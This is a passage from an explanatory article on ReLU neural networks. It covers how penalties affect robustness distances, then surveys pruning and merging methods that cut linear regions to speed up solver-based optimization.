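|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 10,000 |
| With penalty, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0092 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0297 | 8,523 |

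At equal accuracy, the median distance became 15 times as large, but it was still only a little over two gray levels in one pixel. In the last network, some regions contained similar-looking digits with different labels, such as a 1 and a 7, so one linear function had to separate them.

Exact distances required too much computation on Caltech-256. The penalty reduced the median worst-case distortion of the gradient by about 6%, with slightly higher accuracy. This is a much smaller improvement than on MNIST, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

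### Fewer regions for optimization

Engineers sometimes replace a slow simulation with a trained ReLU network, then use a solver to search for the input that gives the best output. The solver assigns each neuron an on/off variable, as in exact region counting, and each region in the search area corresponds to one possible combination of on/off values. Fewer regions should therefore make the search faster.

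In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of regions after training. They run sample inputs through the network and look for neurons that are off for at least 90% of them. If a limited bias change would keep such a neuron off for all the samples, they make the change and delete the neuron. They then merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. Finally, they shift the biases of neurons that are almost always on to keep those neurons on. At each step, they adjust the next layer's biases to compensate for the average error. In a small random network, the three steps reduced the number of regions from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44, while the output stayed almost the same.

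On a standard two-input test function, networks with five layers of 25 neurons lost 16% of their regions on average, and the solver's time fell from 147 to 49 seconds. The networks explained 98.75% of the function's variance, down from 99.97%. In a larger problem, planning aviation fuel production with three embedded networks, solving times fell by about 40–50% for networks trained with an ℓ₁ penalty (a penalty on the absolute values of the weights). However, approximation errors left two of the planning problems without a feasible solution.

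The number of regions was still a poor predictor of solving time. On the test function, networks trained with the ℓ₁ penalty had more regions than those trained without it (8,560 compared with 6,717 on average), yet the solver took 10 seconds instead of 147. Removing 18% of their regions did not speed up the solver further unless it also received tighter limits on each neuron's values.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) links faster solving under an ℓ₁ penalty to neurons that stay on or off over the whole search area and so need no on/off variable. It also found more linear regions in networks trained with dropout.
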